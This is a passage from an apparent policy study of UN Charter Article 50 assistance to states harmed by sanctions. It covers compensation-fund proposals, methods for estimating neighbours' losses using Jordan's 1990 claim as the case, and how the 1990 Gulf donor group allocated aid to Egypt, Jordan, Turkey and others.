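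Compulsory dues would have dealt with the main weakness of appeals, which was that a neighbouring state could not predict how much donors would give. Payments could still have arrived late, because several members, above all the United States, were far behind with their UN dues in the 1990s. Some governments suggested dividing the cost by the formula the UN uses for peacekeeping, which the Council also orders. That formula charges the five permanent members more than their ordinary share, so the states with the most control over sanctions would have paid a larger share of the compensation.

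A permanent fund would already have held some money when the sanctions began. A separate fund for each case would have let the Council match the sum to the likely losses, but the Council would have had to negotiate over money while still trying to agree on the sanctions.

Neither design dealt convincingly with how much money would be needed. Some supporters wanted a fund open to every UN member that would cover governments' losses as well as claims by companies and individuals. The Iraq claimants alone had reported losses of more than twenty times the UN's annual regular budget. Several governments thought that savings in the Secretariat and existing reserves would make new contributions unnecessary, which was plainly unrealistic for claims on that scale. Replies from international agencies included a suggestion to withhold aid from the target and give it to the states that sanctions had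 harmed, but this would have raised little when the target was an oil exporter like Iraq.

### Assessments in advance, and the objections

Other proposals were meant to limit the losses before they happened. Some delegations wanted the Secretariat to write an "economic impact statement" before the Council decided on sanctions. Others wanted a committee to consult the countries likely to suffer and look for sanctions that would hurt them less. Boutros-Ghali supported a milder version, in which the Secretariat would prepare background material on the neighbours' economies. This material could stay confidential, and the Council would remain free to impose whatever measures it chose.

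Opponents pointed out that sanctions are an alternative to force, and argued that the Council could become paralysed if it had to find money for compensation before imposing them. The Iraq case supports a similar objection to requiring full assessments in advance. The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after the invasion, whereas the UN envoy took about four weeks to report on Jordan alone. The objection is weaker against a permanent fund, which would not have delayed the vote.

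Some governments also doubted that anyone could separate the losses caused by sanctions from those caused by the crisis behind them. They preferred to leave help to the IMF and the World Bank, which already had the staff and the money. The World Bank's president told Boutros-Ghali in April 1993 that the Bank needed no new instruments. But a neighbouring state has to repay what it borrows, so a loan spreads its loss over more years and, unless the terms are very soft, moves little of that loss to anyone else.

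The United States was still resisting in October 1999, when the General Assembly's legal committee debated the question. The United Nations press release *Affected States Urge Consultation, Preliminary Assessment and Hardship Exceptions* (1999) records the speeches. The American delegate, John Arbogast, warned against "unwise exceptions" and against prior assessments that caused damaging delay or overemphasized the effects on other countries. He wanted practical improvements, such as better working methods in the sanctions committees, instead of "sterile and wasteful theological debate". He also thanked Japan's delegate for reminding the meeting of members' actual legal obligations.

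Malawi's delegate, whose country had made one of the first claims in 1967, argued that UN members should share the costs of sanctions just as they share the costs of peacekeeping, but said they still lacked the political will to do so. Turkey's delegate instead proposed commercial exemptions that would let neighbours that traded heavily with the target keep buying and selling particular goods.

### What the UN adopted

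The reformers won better procedures but no fund. In September 1993 the General Assembly invited the Council to consider help such as credit lines and export promotion. Its list included only voluntary funds, so the compulsory contributions had already been dropped. Boutros-Ghali's report two months later did not endorse a permanent fund either. It proposed that the Council assign claims to a committee in the same resolution that imposed the sanctions, as the Council had done for Libya in 1992 but not for Iraq or Yugoslavia.

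Later changes were small. The UN General Assembly's *Implementation of Charter provisions related to assistance to 3rd States* (1995) recommended giving affected states easier access to the sanctions committees. vLex's *Assistance to third states affected by UN sanctions considered* summarises guidelines that Boutros-Ghali proposed in August 1996. Committees would deal with requests quickly, and the Council would invite affected members to its meetings and those of its committees. These steps would have given Bulgaria a faster and better hearing in 1990, but they would not have brought it more money.

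In June 1998 a group of experts meeting at the UN went further and suggested funding relief much like peacekeeping. Carver and Hulsmann found that when the Secretary-General asked all governments for their views on the experts' report, only five replied: Belarus, Poland, Russia, Slovakia and Ukraine. Three of the five had made claims over Iraq or Yugoslavia. Most governments that had not recently lost money apparently cared little about the question.

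The Special Committee was still divided when it met in April 1999. Some delegations wanted a fund based on assessed contributions, while others thought it premature to set up any permanent mechanism (United Nations, 1999). The committee recommended that the Assembly continue to consider the experts' findings. A working group of the Security Council finished its review of sanctions in 2006 but made no recommendations that explicitly dealt with helping third states.

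### Why the claims dried up

By then there was less demand for relief, because the Council had moved from complete embargoes to targeted sanctions, such as arms embargoes, travel bans and freezes on the assets of named people. A complete embargo stops a neighbour's trade with an entire country, while targeted sanctions allow most of that trade to continue. In July 2017 the United Nations (2017) reported that all of the Council's sanctions were now targeted, and that its economic department had received no official appeals from third states since 2003.

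Neighbouring states may still have suffered, because the department relied on the Council and its committees to refer cases, and they had not asked it to examine any. Sanctions described as "targeted" can also be broad. On 5 August 2017, three weeks after the date of the UN's report, the Council banned all North Korean exports of coal, iron and seafood. The main buyer was China, which voted for the ban. Because China could have vetoed it, it had little need of Article 50 to get a hearing.

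Consultation has become more routine. Between 2014 and mid-2017, six sanctions committees held twenty meetings with states in the regions concerned, partly to discuss difficulties in carrying out the measures. A neighbouring state can raise its problems at these meetings without making a formal claim. The General Assembly also continues to discuss the subject. In the autumn of 2025, delegates asked the Secretariat to improve its ability to assess the unintended effects of sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*. Assistance to third states was on the Special Committee's agenda again in February 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

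### The restored sanctions on Iran

There is little sign that any state has invoked Article 50 over the UN sanctions on Iran that returned in September 2025. Britain, France and Germany triggered their return under the resolution that had endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement, and by their account six older Council resolutions came back into force. No speaker mentioned Article 50 in the Council's debate on these sanctions on 9 June 2026, recorded in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026). Pakistan, which borders Iran and was one of the 21 claimants in 1990, spoke at length about diplomacy but did not mention any losses from the sanctions. A government could still have written to the Council without anyone raising the letter in that debate.

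Russia and China deny that UN sanctions on Iran ever came back, and Russia maintains that the committee overseeing them ceased to exist in 2015. Because sanctions committees decide by consensus, either country could block a recommendation to help a neighbour of Iran. The two have already blocked the committee's quarterly report, which the American delegate described as entirely factual. Latvia's delegate says the committee still handles requests for exemptions, so a neighbour might have more success asking for permission to trade than for aid.

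A simpler explanation for the lack of claims may be that Iran's neighbours have probably lost much more trade to American sanctions, the fighting in 2026 and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz than to the UN measures. Britain's delegate described the UN measures as targeted at Iran's nuclear programme and the people and organisations linked to it. Article 50 applies only to measures taken by the Security Council, so it does not cover the losses from other causes. For the same reason, a country that loses trade because of the European Union's sanctions on Russia has no claim under Article 50.

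## How a neighbour's losses are counted

Compensating a frontline state requires an estimate of how much the sanctions have cost it. The UN had no agreed method for this when the claims over Iraq arrived in 1990, so its staff and the 661 Committee's working group devised one while handling them. Boutros-Ghali set out a fuller version in his 1993 report, but it did not become standard practice. In 1996 he was still proposing that claimants adopt a common method, according to vLex. Several of the choices his method leaves open can change the estimate by hundreds of millions of dollars.

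### Sanctions losses and crisis losses

Sanctions usually follow a war or some other crisis that does economic damage of its own. When Iraq invaded Kuwait, for example, oil became more expensive even for countries that had never traded with either. Under Boutros-Ghali's rule, a claim should focus on what a state loses directly by carrying out the Council's measures. A state could therefore count a cancelled shipment to Baghdad, but not the higher price of oil it bought elsewhere.

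This rule is hard to apply because losses are usually measured by comparing a country's trade with its earlier trend, and the gap includes the effects of every other change as well. Many of Yugoslavia's neighbours were moving from communism to a market economy when the sanctions began, which would have disrupted their trade anyway. In the Iraq case, governments generally accepted that idle refineries and abandoned joint ventures were effects of the sanctions, but they disagreed about returning migrant workers and the many refugees who entered Jordan.

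Claimants had little reason to strictly separate losses caused by sanctions from other losses. Lebanon told the Council in a letter published by the United Nations that it was losing exports worth $250 million a year. This figure combined lost sales to Iraq, Jordan and the Gulf, but the embargo applied only to Iraq and occupied Kuwait. Lebanese firms could still legally supply the other markets.

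### From lost trade to lost money

Boutros-Ghali sorted direct losses into three groups. Trade losses cover goods and services, including transport. Financial losses include workers' remittances, frozen savings, cancelled loans and unpaid debts. Sectoral losses come from a special link between one industry and the target, such as a refinery's supply of Iraqi crude. Adding up the business that has stopped would overstate the loss in each group, because some costs stop too.

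Suppose a country exports $100 million of goods a year to the target and imports $40 million of materials to make them. When sanctions end the sales, it loses $100 million in foreign currency but no longer spends $40 million on materials, so its net foreign-exchange loss is $60 million a year.

The loss to the whole economy is normally smaller than the $60 million in lost foreign earnings, because the workers and machines can produce something else. If they can add $25 million of value by producing for the home market, the country is $35 million poorer. Which figure matters depends on the problem. A government that is running out of dollars to pay for imports needs $60 million, even though its people have lost only $35 million of income.

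When a country can replace imports from the target with the same goods from another supplier, its loss is only the extra amount it pays. A country that paid the target $16 for a barrel of oil and now pays $20 elsewhere loses $4 a barrel. The original purchase price is not a loss, because the country no longer pays it to the target. If the target sold on low-interest credit, the loss is the extra interest on a commercial loan. When nobody can replace an import, such as the electricity Romania bought from Yugoslavia, the resulting lost production can be worth far more than the import.

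If the target was giving the goods away, the discount is the full price. From 1991 to 1993 Iraq supplied Jordan with 33,000 barrels of oil a day free of charge and sold it more at about $16 a barrel, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Management of the Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005). At $16, the free oil was worth:

33,000 barrels × 365 days × $16 = $193 million a year

The result depends on the price of replacement oil. If Jordan would have had to pay $20 a barrel, the gift was worth about $241 million.

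Financial losses need similar adjustments. A state can count only the part of a lost grant that it expected to receive during the period, not the total the donor had pledged. If the state has stopped repaying its debts to the target, it has to subtract the repayments it is saving.

### One-off and recurrent losses

A cancelled building contract is a one-time loss, while export losses recur each year but usually shrink as firms find other customers. Suppose a country's builders lose $50 million when the sanctions begin, and its exporters lose $60 million in the first year, $30 million in the second and nothing in the third. The country loses $110 million in the first year and $140 million over three years. Multiplying the first-year loss by three would overstate the total as $330 million.

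Boutros-Ghali suggested that committees concentrate on losses in the first six to twelve months and update the estimates later. This avoids guessing how quickly firms will adapt, but it measures losses when they are highest. Under an embargo as long as the one on Iraq, most of the loss comes after that period, so the updates matter more than the original claim.

### Jordan's claim

On 20 August 1990 Jordan told the Council that it would lose at least $1.5 billion a year. The claim covered exports, transit fees, subsidised oil, remittances, debt repayments and aid, according to *Jordan Estimates Cost of Crisis at $1.56bn* (Middle East Economic Survey, 1990). Some private economists thought the real figure was closer to $3.5 billion.

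The Independent Inquiry Committee found that Jordan's total included $310 million that Iraq owed it. Iraq could default on that debt only once, so it did not belong in Jordan's expected annual loss. Without it, the annual claim falls to about $1.2 billion. Jordan was also still accepting Iraqi oil as repayment, so it was not losing the money at all.

The letter separately mentioned that Jordan had guaranteed $2.6 billion of Iraqi debt to an unnamed third party. Jordan would lose money on the guarantee only if Iraq defaulted and the creditor made Jordan pay.

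Within weeks the Jordanian and Egyptian governments had published much higher estimates, according to MEES's *Four Countries Announce Official Estimates of Gulf Crisis Losses* (1990). By mid-October Jordan had produced four estimates, and the World Bank and the US government had made their own.

### Ripert's assessment

Jean Ripert, the UN envoy, spent 10 to 15 October in Amman. He asked Jordanian officials to agree on a single set of figures with his staff and to write down every assumption. The resulting figures are in Pérez de Cuéllar (1990), *Carta de fecha 22 de octubre de 1990*, the letter that forwarded Ripert's report to the Council. The table gives his estimates in millions of dollars, with small differences due to rounding. The 1991 figures assume the embargo would last all year, and the ranges reflect different oil prices.

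| Loss | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Exports of goods | 229 | 756 |
| Transport | 103 | 340 |
| Workers' remittances | 122 | 318 |
| Travel and tourism | 274 | 487 |
| **Sanctions losses if Jordan kept buying Iraqi oil** | **728** | **1,901** |
| Extra cost of oil from another supplier | 115–138 | 257–479 |
| Iraqi debt no longer repaid in oil | 110 | 145 |
| **Sanctions losses if Jordan changed supplier** | **952–975** | **2,303–2,525** |
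| Other losses from the crisis | 568 | 1,122 |
| **All losses** | **1,520–1,543** | **3,426–3,648** |

Ripert's estimate for a full year was well above Jordan's original claim, so an outside assessor does not always cut the figure. But most of his data came from the Jordanian government. For most items he also measured the loss against the targets in Jordan's economic programme with the IMF, which assumed that exports would grow by 10 per cent in 1991. Jordan's economy had shrunk in both 1988 and 1989. If Jordan would have missed those targets anyway, some of the shortfall was unrelated to Iraq.

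Iraq and Kuwait bought 26 per cent of Jordan's exports in 1989, and Ripert counted all of that trade as lost. He also counted as lost 40 per cent of Jordan's exports to other countries, because the embargo had disrupted shipping through Aqaba, the country's only port. These other exports make up more than half of the export loss. He did not deduct the cost of the imported materials used to make the exports. If Jordanian exporters relied on imports as heavily as the factories in the earlier example, the foreign-exchange loss for 1991 would be about $454 million instead of $756 million.

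Tourism was the largest item for 1990, and the most doubtful. Ripert could not separate the effect of the embargo from that of the region's worsening security. He attributed the whole loss to the sanctions because Jordan depended so heavily on visitors from Kuwait and the rest of the Gulf. That seems too generous, since most tourists would avoid a country next to a likely war even if its neighbour were not under sanctions.

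Jordan's loss could be put at about $0.7 billion for 1991 if only lost transport income and lost exports to Iraq and Kuwait are counted, or at $3.6 billion if every loss from the crisis is included. Both figures come from the same worksheets, and a donor could defend either.

Even the generous figure leaves out the cost of supporting Jordanians who had come home from the Gulf. The World Bank (1990) expected them to add about $90 million to government spending. American officials, who also counted the cost of creating jobs for them, estimated $200 million for 1990 and $520 million for 1991.

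For oil, Ripert applied the discount rule. Iraq was offering Jordan 41,000 barrels a day at $16.40 and another 11,000 free, an average of $12.93 a barrel. His low estimate for 1991 assumed that Jordan would pay $25 elsewhere, so he counted a loss of $12.07 a barrel, or about $222 million a year, rather than the full cost of the oil, about $460 million. Oil prices fell to around $20 soon after the war began in January 1991, and at that price the extra cost would have been only about $130 million.

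These distinctions soon disappeared from the public argument. That same month Jordan's crown prince, Hassan Bin Talal (1991), wrote in *Creating Lasting Wounds on Innocent Victims* that Ripert had put the country's losses for 1990 and 1991 at "at least $5.2 billion". But that was Ripert's highest estimate, and it covered every loss from the crisis, including the cost of replacing Iraqi oil that Jordan was still buying. His estimate of the losses from the sanctions, with Jordan still buying that oil, was $2.6 billion.

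The World Bank estimated that the crisis had cost Jordan about 30 per cent of its national product, compared with 4 per cent for Egypt, the next worst affected. Boutros-Ghali advised assessors to consider both the size of a country's losses and its ability to absorb them. Jordan could absorb very little, because the payments due on its foreign debt in 1990 already equalled 30 per cent of its output.

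### Estimates from trade statistics

Economists have tried to measure neighbours' losses without relying on the neighbours' own figures. Their usual tool is the gravity model, which predicts how much two countries will trade from the size of their economies and the distance between them. A simple version looks like this:

ln(trade) = a + b × ln(GDP₁ × GDP₂) − c × ln(distance) + d × S

S equals 1 in years when one of the two countries borders a state under sanctions, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient d measures how far the neighbour's trade departs from the prediction. If d were −0.10, the neighbour would be trading roughly 10 per cent less than expected.

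*Innocent or Not-so-innocent Bystanders* (Slavov 2007) uses a gravity model to test two opposite predictions about UN sanctions. If sanctions cut trade routes and raise transport costs, the target's land neighbours should trade less with the rest of the world. If the neighbours are smuggling, they should trade more, because they also buy and sell on the target's behalf. Slavov found that the neighbours' trade with the rest of the world tends to fall, so the disruption usually outweighs the smuggling.

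This makes Ripert's decision to count lost exports to countries other than Iraq and Kuwait more reasonable, but it does not confirm that 40 per cent was the right share. It also can't be converted directly into a compensation sum, because a fall in trade includes imports that the country no longer has to pay for and leaves out remittances and unpaid debts. UN sanctions often coincide with wars, and separating the effects of the two is as difficult with a gravity model as it was for Ripert. The average also hides large differences between neighbours, some of whose trade has risen substantially.

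*From Imposition to Lifting* (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent benchmark for lost trade with the target itself. It combines a gravity model with a comparison of trade before, during and after sanctions, and finds that sanctions reduce trade between the countries imposing them and the target by 58 per cent. This is 50 per cent larger than the paper's estimate using the traditional statistical method, so older studies may have understated the loss.

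Ripert assumed that Jordan would lose all its expected exports to Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, and counted a gross loss of about $354 million. If Jordan had lost 58 per cent of them, the loss would have been about $205 million. Ripert's assumption was closer to what the embargo required, since Resolution 661 banned almost all trade and the 58 per cent is an average that includes much narrower sanctions. But the difference shows how much a claim can overstate the loss if it treats a legal ban as a complete halt in trade.

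### Smuggling and diverted trade

Boutros-Ghali's method has no entry for smuggling profits, which can easily change the result, and a government asking for help was unlikely to volunteer them. The country in the earlier example loses $60 million in net export earnings. If its traders import $200 million of goods and smuggle them to the target for $250 million, their $50 million profit reduces the national loss to $10 million. If the target pays $270 million, the country as a whole is $10 million better off, although the exporters who lost their customers may see none of the gain. Trade statistics may include the extra imports but not the smuggled exports.

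Discounts from the target can be worth even more. In early 2002, for example, Syria was buying Iraqi oil at half price. Assuming it bought 180,000 barrels a day and the world price was about $24 a barrel, it was saving nearly $790 million a year, which would outweigh a very large loss of ordinary exports.

A neighbour that has not joined the sanctions can also profit legally, because its firms can take over the customers that firms from the sanctioning countries leave behind. In *Not-so-innocent bystanders*, Daria Suprunenko examined trade between 2002 and 2022 and found that neighbours on good terms with the target exported more machinery and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses) to it. Machinery exports rose in weight as well as value, so higher prices alone do not explain the increase. For dual-use goods the increase was in value, so higher prices could explain it.

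This affects how much to pay. Boutros-Ghali's method compares a state's position under sanctions with its position before them. But the loss L in the participation condition depends on what the state could earn now if it stopped enforcing sanctions, which can be much more than it earned before them once the target offers better terms.

Ripert's oil estimate, for example, took account of the 11,000 free barrels a day that Iraq had only recently offered Jordan. He included them in the price that another supplier would have to match. At his lower price, changing supplier would then have added $222 million to Jordan's crude bill in 1991. Without the free oil, the increase would have been about $160 million, measured against the $16.40 that Jordan was otherwise being charged. The free oil had therefore added about $60 million a year to the cost of persuading Jordan to buy elsewhere.

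## Aid in cash, from UN appeals to the 1990 donor group

To cover the losses of a sanctioned country's neighbours, the UN appealed to all governments and let each decide whether to give. In September 1990 the United States instead brought rich governments together in the Gulf Crisis Financial Coordination Group, which had no connection with the UN. The group raised far more money than any UN appeal, but most of it was for Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, and neither Egypt nor Turkey had made a claim under Article 50. Within a year the donors had largely stopped making new pledges, although the sanctions on Iraq lasted until 2003.

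### Zambia and Mozambique

Rhodesia closed its border with Zambia in January 1973, in retaliation for guerrilla attacks from Zambian territory. It soon offered to reopen the border, but President Kenneth Kaunda kept Zambia's side shut and sent the country's trade by longer routes. On 2 February the Security Council praised Zambia for applying the sanctions strictly and told a mission to find out what the country needed. The mission worked with six UN experts and reported on 6 March, according to the United Nations report of 1993. Four days later the Council endorsed its findings and asked all states for money, equipment and technical help.

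The Secretary-General, Kurt Waldheim, then put a senior official, Robert Jackson, in charge of the effort. On 15 November Jackson told the first meeting on aid to Zambia that the appeal had covered the country's capital costs for 1973 in full. Similar meetings followed every year. The appeal probably did well because it was for a single country and the mission had set out transport needs that a donor could offer to meet.

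On top of the capital costs, Zambia had to pay more to export each tonne of copper by the longer routes. In a series of resolutions between 1973 and 1979, the UN's Economic and Social Council thanked the donors and complained that the aid was insufficient.

In October 1978 Kaunda reopened the railway through Rhodesia. By then Zambia's other routes were failing. Civil war had closed the line across Angola to the Atlantic in 1975. The new Chinese-built railway to Dar es Salaam in Tanzania could not carry enough, and the port was badly congested. Zambian farmers needed fertiliser before the rains, and much of it was stuck on the way. Copper, which earned nearly all the country's foreign currency, was also waiting for transport, and its price was low.

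Kaunda still opposed the Rhodesian government, and guerrillas fighting it continued to operate from Zambia, but the cost of enforcing the sanctions had risen faster than the aid. More money might have bought locomotives, but probably not in time for planting, and no donor could have reopened the railway through Angola. At its 1978 session the General Assembly asked the Security Council to examine Zambia's situation urgently and propose further help.

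After the Security Council appealed for aid to Mozambique in March 1976, the Secretary-General opened a special account for contributions. As with Zambia, the Economic and Social Council thanked the donors and regretted that they had given less than the country needed.

Rhodesian forces were also attacking Mozambique. In June 1977 the Council asked governments to help Mozambique strengthen its defences and recover from the destruction. The 1993 report treats this damage as falling outside Article 50 because it came from the attacks, not the loss of trade. The legal distinction is reasonable, but Mozambique had to pay for both. A government deciding whether to close its border has to consider how the target might retaliate, which an estimate of lost trade does not cover.

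The General Assembly kept passing resolutions that cited the 1976 appeal for Mozambique after the Security Council had ended the sanctions and Rhodesia had become independent Zimbabwe in 1980. By then the resolutions were ordinary requests for development aid, since Mozambique no longer had any sanctions to enforce.

### The appeal for Yugoslavia's neighbours

By November 1993 Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary, Macedonia, Romania, Slovakia and Ukraine had asked to consult the Security Council about the sanctions on Yugoslavia. Uganda had also asked for help, because the sanctions had stopped a Yugoslav company's work on an important road there. The sanctions committee recommended aid for Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania, Uganda and Ukraine in July and for Albania in August. Macedonia and Slovakia were still waiting in November.

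Boutros-Ghali wrote to the world's foreign ministers on behalf of the six countries in July and September. Of the eleven governments that had replied by November, only Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Liechtenstein, the Netherlands and Turkey gave details of their aid. The United States, Japan, Germany and France had not answered.

A government that did not reply may still have been giving aid. The IMF, the World Bank and the new European development bank had not answered either, and all three were lending in eastern Europe. But most of that lending supported the move from communism to a market economy, and Romania would have needed it even if Yugoslavia had been at peace. Without replies, Boutros-Ghali could not tell the Council whether anyone was paying for the effects of the sanctions.

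The neighbours then went to the General Assembly. Nine states put the subject on the Assembly's agenda, including Croatia, the Czech Republic and Moldova, which had not asked the Council for consultations. In December 1993 the Assembly responded with another appeal for aid.

### How the United States set up the donor group

Nicholas Brady, the US Treasury Secretary, went to Tokyo on 7 September 1990, a month after the Council imposed sanctions on Iraq, and asked Japan for money. He brought US government estimates of what the frontline states would need: $4.1 billion for Turkey, $3.0 billion for Egypt and $2.0 to $2.1 billion for Jordan. With help for other countries, the total was $10.5 to $11.5 billion. Koji Kashiwaya, a World Bank official, recorded the estimates in a memo now in the World Bank's *Moeen Qureshi Files* (1990).

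Brady wanted donors to pay $3.5 billion by the end of September, mostly for refugees, food and oil. He wanted them to commit the rest by the end of October and pay it during 1991. At this point the 661 Committee had not yet set up the working group that would examine claims under Article 50.

The US government suggested putting the money in a single trust fund. Japan opposed this when officials from the G7, the seven largest industrial democracies, met in Paris on 10 September. It proposed a separate support group for each frontline state, made up of the World Bank, the IMF, the G7 and the wealthy Arab states. The European governments agreed, and most of the G7 wanted the World Bank to chair the groups. France wanted a donor government as co-chair because it feared that the Bank would dwell on technical issues.

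American officials still insisted on one meeting for all three countries, chaired by the United States. They argued that this was the only way to raise as much military and economic aid as possible. The Japanese government had domestic reasons to resist, since many members of parliament thought the government had already conceded too much to the Americans. Kashiwaya also worried that aid with strong political motives would make it harder for the recipients to carry out economic reforms.

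The compromise gave the United States a single group but not the trust fund, so each donor kept control of its own money. British ministers described the arrangement to Parliament (Hansard 1991). The US Treasury chaired and staffed the group, any country that gave aid could join, and the IMF and the World Bank attended as advisers. The group met in Washington and in Rome, where the country holding the European Community's presidency shared the chair.

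The following month Lord Kennet, a member of the House of Lords, asked the government to try to place the group under the UN. He argued that the US Treasury's first responsibility had to be to the United States. The government answered that doing so would serve "no useful purpose" (Hansard, 1991).

In testimony included in the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Press Releases* (1991), David Mulford, the Treasury official responsible for international affairs, told Congress that offsetting the frontline states' economic losses enabled them to keep enforcing the sanctions. The aid was therefore a side payment by the donors' own description. But Brady had asked Japan for both economic aid and money towards the military effort at the same meeting, and the two aims were hard to separate in practice.

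### Who paid, and on what terms

On 5 November 1990, thirteen weeks after the sanctions began, the group announced commitments of $10.4 billion to Egypt, Jordan and Turkey. According to Hansard (1990), the Gulf states had pledged $6.0 billion, the European Community $2.2 billion and other donors $2.2 billion. The United States was raising money mainly from other governments, and the total Mulford later gave Congress covered only those governments' commitments. The British government promised £60 million through the Community's package and told Parliament that its main contribution was troops.

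The terms varied from donor to donor. In September, Britain and Germany had argued for grants, while Japan and Italy preferred cheap loans. The European Community used both when it divided $685 million during the war. The Los Angeles Times' *The Gulf War* gives the split as a $240 million grant for Egypt, a $205 million grant for Jordan and a $240 million interest-free loan for Turkey. The Community's member states had separately given $1.37 billion.

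Japan announced $2 billion of cheap finance on 14 September, a week after Brady's visit. It allocated $600 million of this to the three frontline states, at 1 per cent interest over 30 years. In December, however, Japan lent Jordan $83 million at a higher rate, 2.9 per cent over 25 years, with no repayments for the first seven, according to MEES's *Recent Aid Agreements* (1990). France gave Jordan a $20 million grant in the same period.

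The group's totals include both grants and loans, although a dollar lent is worth less to the recipient than a dollar given. If Jordan would otherwise have had to borrow at 10 per cent, and it repaid the Japanese loan in equal yearly instalments from the eighth year to the twenty-fifth, its repayments and interest, discounted at that rate, would come to about 46 cents for each dollar borrowed. The $83 million loan would then have been worth about as much to Jordan as a gift of $45 million. If much of a package is loans like this, its value to the neighbour is considerably less than the announced sum.

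### Why the totals differ

Published totals for the group range from $10.4 billion to $16.2 billion, mostly because their dates differ and the first covers only three countries. The later figures come from Mulford's testimony, the 1993 United Nations report and *Persian Gulf* (1991), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. The table gives the amounts in billions of dollars.

| Date | Pledged to all countries | Pledged to Egypt, Jordan and Turkey | Paid | Source |
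|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 1990 | – | 10.4 | – | Hansard |
| 17 January 1991 | 13.4 | 10.5 | – | Hansard |
| 14 February 1991 | 14.1 | 11.0 | – | Hansard |
| 20 February 1991 | 14.7 | – | 6.7 | U.S. Treasury |
| About March 1991 | 15.7 | – | 8.3 | United Nations |
| October 1991 | 16.2 | – | 10.6 | GAO |

Pledges seem to have grown by $3 billion between November and January, but the three main recipients gained only about $0.1 billion. The other $2.9 billion was for countries that the November figure left out. The Gulf states' share of the total rose by $2.8 billion, so they were probably paying for most of the aid to those countries.

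The $15.7 billion and the $8.3 billion in the United Nations report are not final figures, although the report dates them only to "1990-1991". MEES's *Gulf Crisis Committee Has Paid Out $8.3mn* (1991) quoted Mulford on the $8.3 billion in mid-March 1991, and the donors had paid another $2.3 billion by October. The MEES headline gives the figure in millions, but the article gives it in billions.

The donors had paid 46 per cent of their pledges by February 1991, 53 per cent by March and 65 per cent by October. The March figure, used in the earlier illustration of the participation condition, fairly describes what had arrived seven months into the sanctions but underestimates what a frontline state would eventually receive.

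The delay still mattered. Donors had promised that the $13.4 billion announced in January would be paid by the end of 1991. Two months before that deadline, $5.6 billion of the group's pledges was unpaid. Some of this was for development projects, which lenders usually fund as the work proceeds. Money paid that way does little for a government that needs dollars immediately for imports.

The same allies paid more promptly to the United States, which had more ways to press for its money than Jordan did. They had pledged about $54 billion towards American military costs, which Hansard (1991) confirms was separate from the group's aid, and by mid-November 1991 they had paid 94 per cent of it. About a third of the economic aid still had not arrived that autumn. Saudi Arabia was slow to pay towards both, according to MERIP's *Arab Economics After the Gulf War* (1991).

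### Did the money follow losses or politics?

Jordan had lost by far the most for its size, so it should have come first if donors had only been compensating for losses. Its share was nearly a fifth of the total in the American estimates from September 1990, even though its economy was much smaller than the other two.

Jordan received less than that share. According to the United Nations report, its aid came to about $1.3 billion between 1990 and 1992. That is roughly 12 per cent of the $10.6 billion the group had paid by October 1991. Including later payments to the other countries would make the share lower. Jordan's aid was about half of the $2.6 billion that Ripert estimated it would lose from the sanctions in 1990 and 1991, even with Iraqi oil still arriving.

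Politics explains much of the gap. Jordan had refused to join the military coalition, and many Gulf governments saw it as a friend of Iraq. American officials told the other G7 governments in September that Saudi Arabia was ready to spend heavily on Egypt and Turkey "but not Jordan". The Gulf states provided most of the group's money, so their opinion of Jordan mattered most.

European aid was much closer to what the losses would suggest. The European Community's grant to Jordan was 85 per cent as large as its grant to Egypt, which had roughly fifteen times as many people. But political considerations affected European aid too. Britain's share of the Community's special aid included £21 million for Israel and £20 million for Jordan (Hansard, 1991). Israel had no trade with Iraq to lose, although Iraqi missiles had hit it during the war.

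Syria had closed its border with Iraq in 1982, and the pipeline that carried Iraqi oil to the Mediterranean, so it lost little direct trade to the embargo. It lost money in other ways and was one of the 21 claimants. But Syria also sent troops to the coalition, and Saudi Arabia gave it at least $1 billion, according to MERIP. That is nearly as much as Jordan received from all its donors in three years.

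#### Egypt's debt

The largest benefit to any of these countries was the cancellation of Egypt's debts. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wrote off $6.6 billion, and Saudi Arabia provided another $1.5 billion in loans and grants. The United States cancelled nearly $7 billion that Egypt owed it for weapons. Together, the three creditors cancelled more than four times the $3.0 billion that the US government thought Egypt needed because of the crisis.

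Other creditors followed in January 1991, when the G7 finance ministers agreed to write off a third of what Egypt owed their governments once it had signed a loan agreement with the IMF (MEES, *Industrialized Nations Give Commitment on Egyptian Debt Write Off*, 1991). In May the Paris Club, through which creditor governments negotiate with debtors, agreed to cut Egypt's debt to its members by half, in stages linked to Egypt's progress with the IMF.

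Cancelling a debt costs the creditor less than its face value if the debtor was never going to repay it all. MERIP notes that Egypt would never have repaid some of the money it owed. If Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had expected to recover only a quarter of their $6.6 billion, for example, the cancellation cost them about $1.7 billion. Relief on this scale is still hard to explain as compensation for sanctions. Egypt controlled the Suez Canal but has no border with Iraq, and its most valuable contributions were the troops it sent to Saudi Arabia and the support it organised among Arab governments.

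The G7's offer alone is weaker evidence of a political reward, because the ministers also offered to cancel a third of Poland's debt at the same meeting. The US Treasury was pressing for relief for Poland to support Polish economic reforms. Egypt might eventually have got some relief on similar grounds. But before the invasion it had disagreed with the IMF over economic policy, and that dispute was still holding up aid in September 1990. The crisis made Egypt's creditors much more willing to be generous.

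Debt relief, like any payment in advance, was also a poor way to keep Egypt enforcing the sanctions. The Paris Club divided its relief into stages, but Egypt qualified for them by meeting economic conditions. Under those conditions, Egypt could have resumed trade with Iraq and still qualified for the next stage.

#### Yemen

Yemen had a seat on the Security Council in 1990. It abstained on Resolution 661, and on 29 November it voted against Resolution 678, which authorised the use of force against Iraq. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that this would be the most expensive "no" vote he ever cast. The United States then cut most of its aid to Yemen. Saudi Arabia had already withdrawn the special residence rights of Yemeni workers in September, and hundreds of thousands of them went home.

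Like the other 20 claimants, Yemen had told the Council that it would enforce the sanctions in full. The 661 Committee recommended aid for it in the same terms as for the others, and the World Bank continued to lend to it. But its biggest loss was the wages its workers had earned in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi government, not the embargo, caused that loss, so under Boutros-Ghali's method it would not have counted as a loss from sanctions.

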